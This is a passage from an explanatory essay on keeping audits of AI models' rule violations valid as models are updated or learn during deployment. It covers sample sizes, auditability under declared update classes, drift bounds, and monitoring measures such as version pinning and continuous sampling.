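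Finding no significant difference between two versions doesn't prove they are equivalent. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 1,000 answers in March and 28 of 1,000 in April. The difference isn't significant (p = 0.24), but the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 0.5 percentage points to a rise of 2.1, so the rate may have doubled. A small enough audit would almost never find a significant difference, and a developer could present that as evidence of stability.

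To claim that the rate hasn't risen much, the auditor has to set the smallest rise that would matter and show that the actual rise is smaller. If that limit is one percentage point and the true rate is still 2%, the auditor needs about 2,400 answers per version for an 80% chance of supporting the claim with 95% confidence. If the limit is a tenth of a percentage point, the auditor needs about 240,000 per version.

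Often the auditor can evaluate one version without comparing it to another. If the developer promises a violation rate of at most 5%, the auditor can draw 1,000 new answers from the April version and compute an interval for its violation rate.

### Approving updates in advance

A developer that updates its model often might prefer to have future versions approved in advance. *On the Hardness of Auditing Model Properties Under Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) studies this for models that make yes-or-no decisions about people. The developer declares a class of models it may switch to. The auditor measures a property of the current model and looks for models in that class that would preserve it. The paper's main example of such a property is statistical parity, another name for the demographic parity gap between two groups.

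*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, another version of the same paper, defines two goals. A class is weakly auditable if, for any ε and δ, an auditor can use a limited number of examples to find, with probability at least 1 − δ, one member whose gap is within ε of the current model's, or as close to it as the class allows. Strong auditability requires the auditor to find all such members and no others. A developer can therefore get one safe update from a weak audit, but needs a strong audit to learn which of its options are safe.

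The paper measures the complexity of a class by its SP (statistical parity) dimension. This resembles the VC dimension but treats two labellings as the same if they produce the same gap between the groups. For example, straight lines can label three points in a plane in all eight ways, so their VC dimension is 3. If two of the points belong to one group and the third to the other, the eight labellings produce only five different gaps, so the SP dimension is log₂ 5, or about 2.3. According to the paper, a weak audit needs on the order of the SP dimension divided by ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

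It also states that no class with infinite VC dimension is weakly or strongly auditable. The proof relies on the SP dimension being at most 0.42 below the VC dimension, which is false in the example of the lines. For weak audits, the conclusion itself seems to be wrong. Take the class of all functions, whose VC dimension is infinite, and suppose the current model approves 30% of one group and 20% of the other. The auditor can estimate this ten-point gap from a random sample, put the first group's inputs in any order, and construct a function that approves the first tenth of them and nobody else. (Some inputs may be so common that no cut-off gives exactly a tenth. These will appear in the sample, so the auditor can copy the model's decisions on them.)

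The conclusion is right for strong audits of this class. Without knowing the input distribution, the auditor can't tell functions that preserve the gap from functions that don't, just as it couldn't distinguish the earlier pair of models that agree on every query.

In experiments on two tables of data about people, small neural networks or random forests replaced a simple statistical model. In two of these experiments, only 7.5% and 12.5% of the candidate replacements preserved the original gap. Most updates within a declared class may therefore change the property, so declaring the class guarantees little by itself.

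Ajarra and Basu leave language models to future work. For a chat model, the developer would have to declare everything that affects the answers: the possible weights, system prompts, filters, routing rules, sampling settings and tools. If that came to 50 complete configurations, the auditor could test each one. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 1,520 prompts per configuration, or 76,000 answers in all, are enough to estimate all 50 violation rates to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. But developers often update a model to fix a problem nobody had foreseen, and they can't list those versions beforehand. A declaration that covers any further training would include so many models that it would hardly restrict anything.

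Statistical parity is also a simpler property than compliance. The model's yes-or-no decisions are the labels, so the auditor only has to count them in each group. A chat model's compliance depends on a judge and on how the rule is interpreted, and the auditor has to generate and judge new answers for every candidate.

Some narrow declarations would still be useful. Suppose the developer promises that its only changes will be filters that replace certain answers with a fixed refusal. A refusal doesn't argue for either side, so the violation rate can't rise, and the March upper limit of 3.1% still applies without any new queries. A limit for a rule about equal treatment wouldn't carry over in this way, because a filter could replace answers only for one party's supporters.

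### Models that learn from their users

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026) considers models whose weights change with each interaction, a kind of learning that had not reached leading models at scale when the paper appeared. The paper's example is a coding assistant that learns from users' reactions. Users who object to a refusal are often legitimate security professionals, so the assistant gradually learns to give in more readily. Nobody attacks it and no developer releases an update, but after six months the results of the original refusal test no longer describe its behavior.

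The article distinguishes such learning from memory, which supplies stored information to a model with fixed weights. An auditor can treat a user's stored notes as part of the prompt and include them in the audit distribution. But if the weights change between an audit in March and use in September, the function itself changes, and no choice of audit prompts can correct for that.

One of its proposals is a "drift bound", which would trigger a new evaluation when the model moves too far from its tested state. The protection depends on how the bound measures distance. If the average total variation distance between the old and new answers to a prompt is at most 0.01, the violation rate can rise by at most one percentage point. But an outside auditor can't measure that distance for free text, and a limit on how far the weights may move doesn't imply a useful limit on the distance between answers.

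A bound on how fast the violation rate itself can rise would be easier to use. Suppose the rate can't rise by more than 0.1 percentage points a day. The average over the last ten days then understates today's rate by at most about half a point, so the auditor can pool ten days of answers and add half a point to the upper limit of the confidence interval. Pooling more days gives a narrower interval but requires a larger allowance for drift. Without some limit on the speed of change, yesterday's answers don't constrain today's rate.

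### Keeping a guarantee current

Regulators or customers could ask for several measures that extend an audit beyond the day it was done:

| Measure | What the auditor can claim | What the claim depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | The original interval still applies | The developer keeps the whole system fixed, not just the weights |
| Notice of changes | The interval applies until the next notice | The notices are complete |
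| Re-audit trigger | A new interval follows each alarm | The monitor detects changes that affect the rule |
| Continuous sampling | An average rate for each period | The auditor keeps paying for new answers and labels |

An audit supports the strongest claim when the model version is pinned, but pinning also preserves that version's faults, since even fixing a known violation creates a new version. Pinning may also protect only the businesses that buy access to that version, while the public uses an app that changes every few weeks.

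A developer can easily give notice of a change, because it knows when it makes one. But providers' responses to questions about suspected changes suggest that few will volunteer the details. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) point out in *Test Before You Deploy* that release notes describe general improvements and rarely say what has become worse. A developer also can't give notice of a fault it hasn't discovered, such as the Anthropic routing problem, which went unnoticed for weeks.

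Chishti and colleagues therefore want the companies that build on a model to run their own tests and adopt an update only if it passes. They propose separate limits for separate risks, so that an improvement in one can't hide a decline in another. This requires the old version to remain available while the tests run. In their small trial with Claude models, a database function written by Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which they take as a sign of a silent change. With only three to five runs per prompt, ordinary randomness could also explain it.

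A trigger based on log probabilities or border inputs costs almost nothing to run, and Chauvin and colleagues recommend using their method this way, as a first check that prompts a fuller investigation. For the political rule, the auditor should add a small set of political prompts, sent through the same app that the public uses. Otherwise the trigger might never detect a change to a filter or to the app's instructions.

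Continuous sampling doesn't require the auditor to notice the change first. An auditor with a budget of 1,000 answers a month can collect about 33 a day instead of all 1,000 on the first of the month. Suppose a faulty system prompt makes the assistant one-sided in half of its political answers for two days in the middle of the month. An audit on the first would miss this. The daily sample would contain about 17 violations on each bad day, compared with fewer than one on a normal day, and the month's average would rise from 2% to about 5%.
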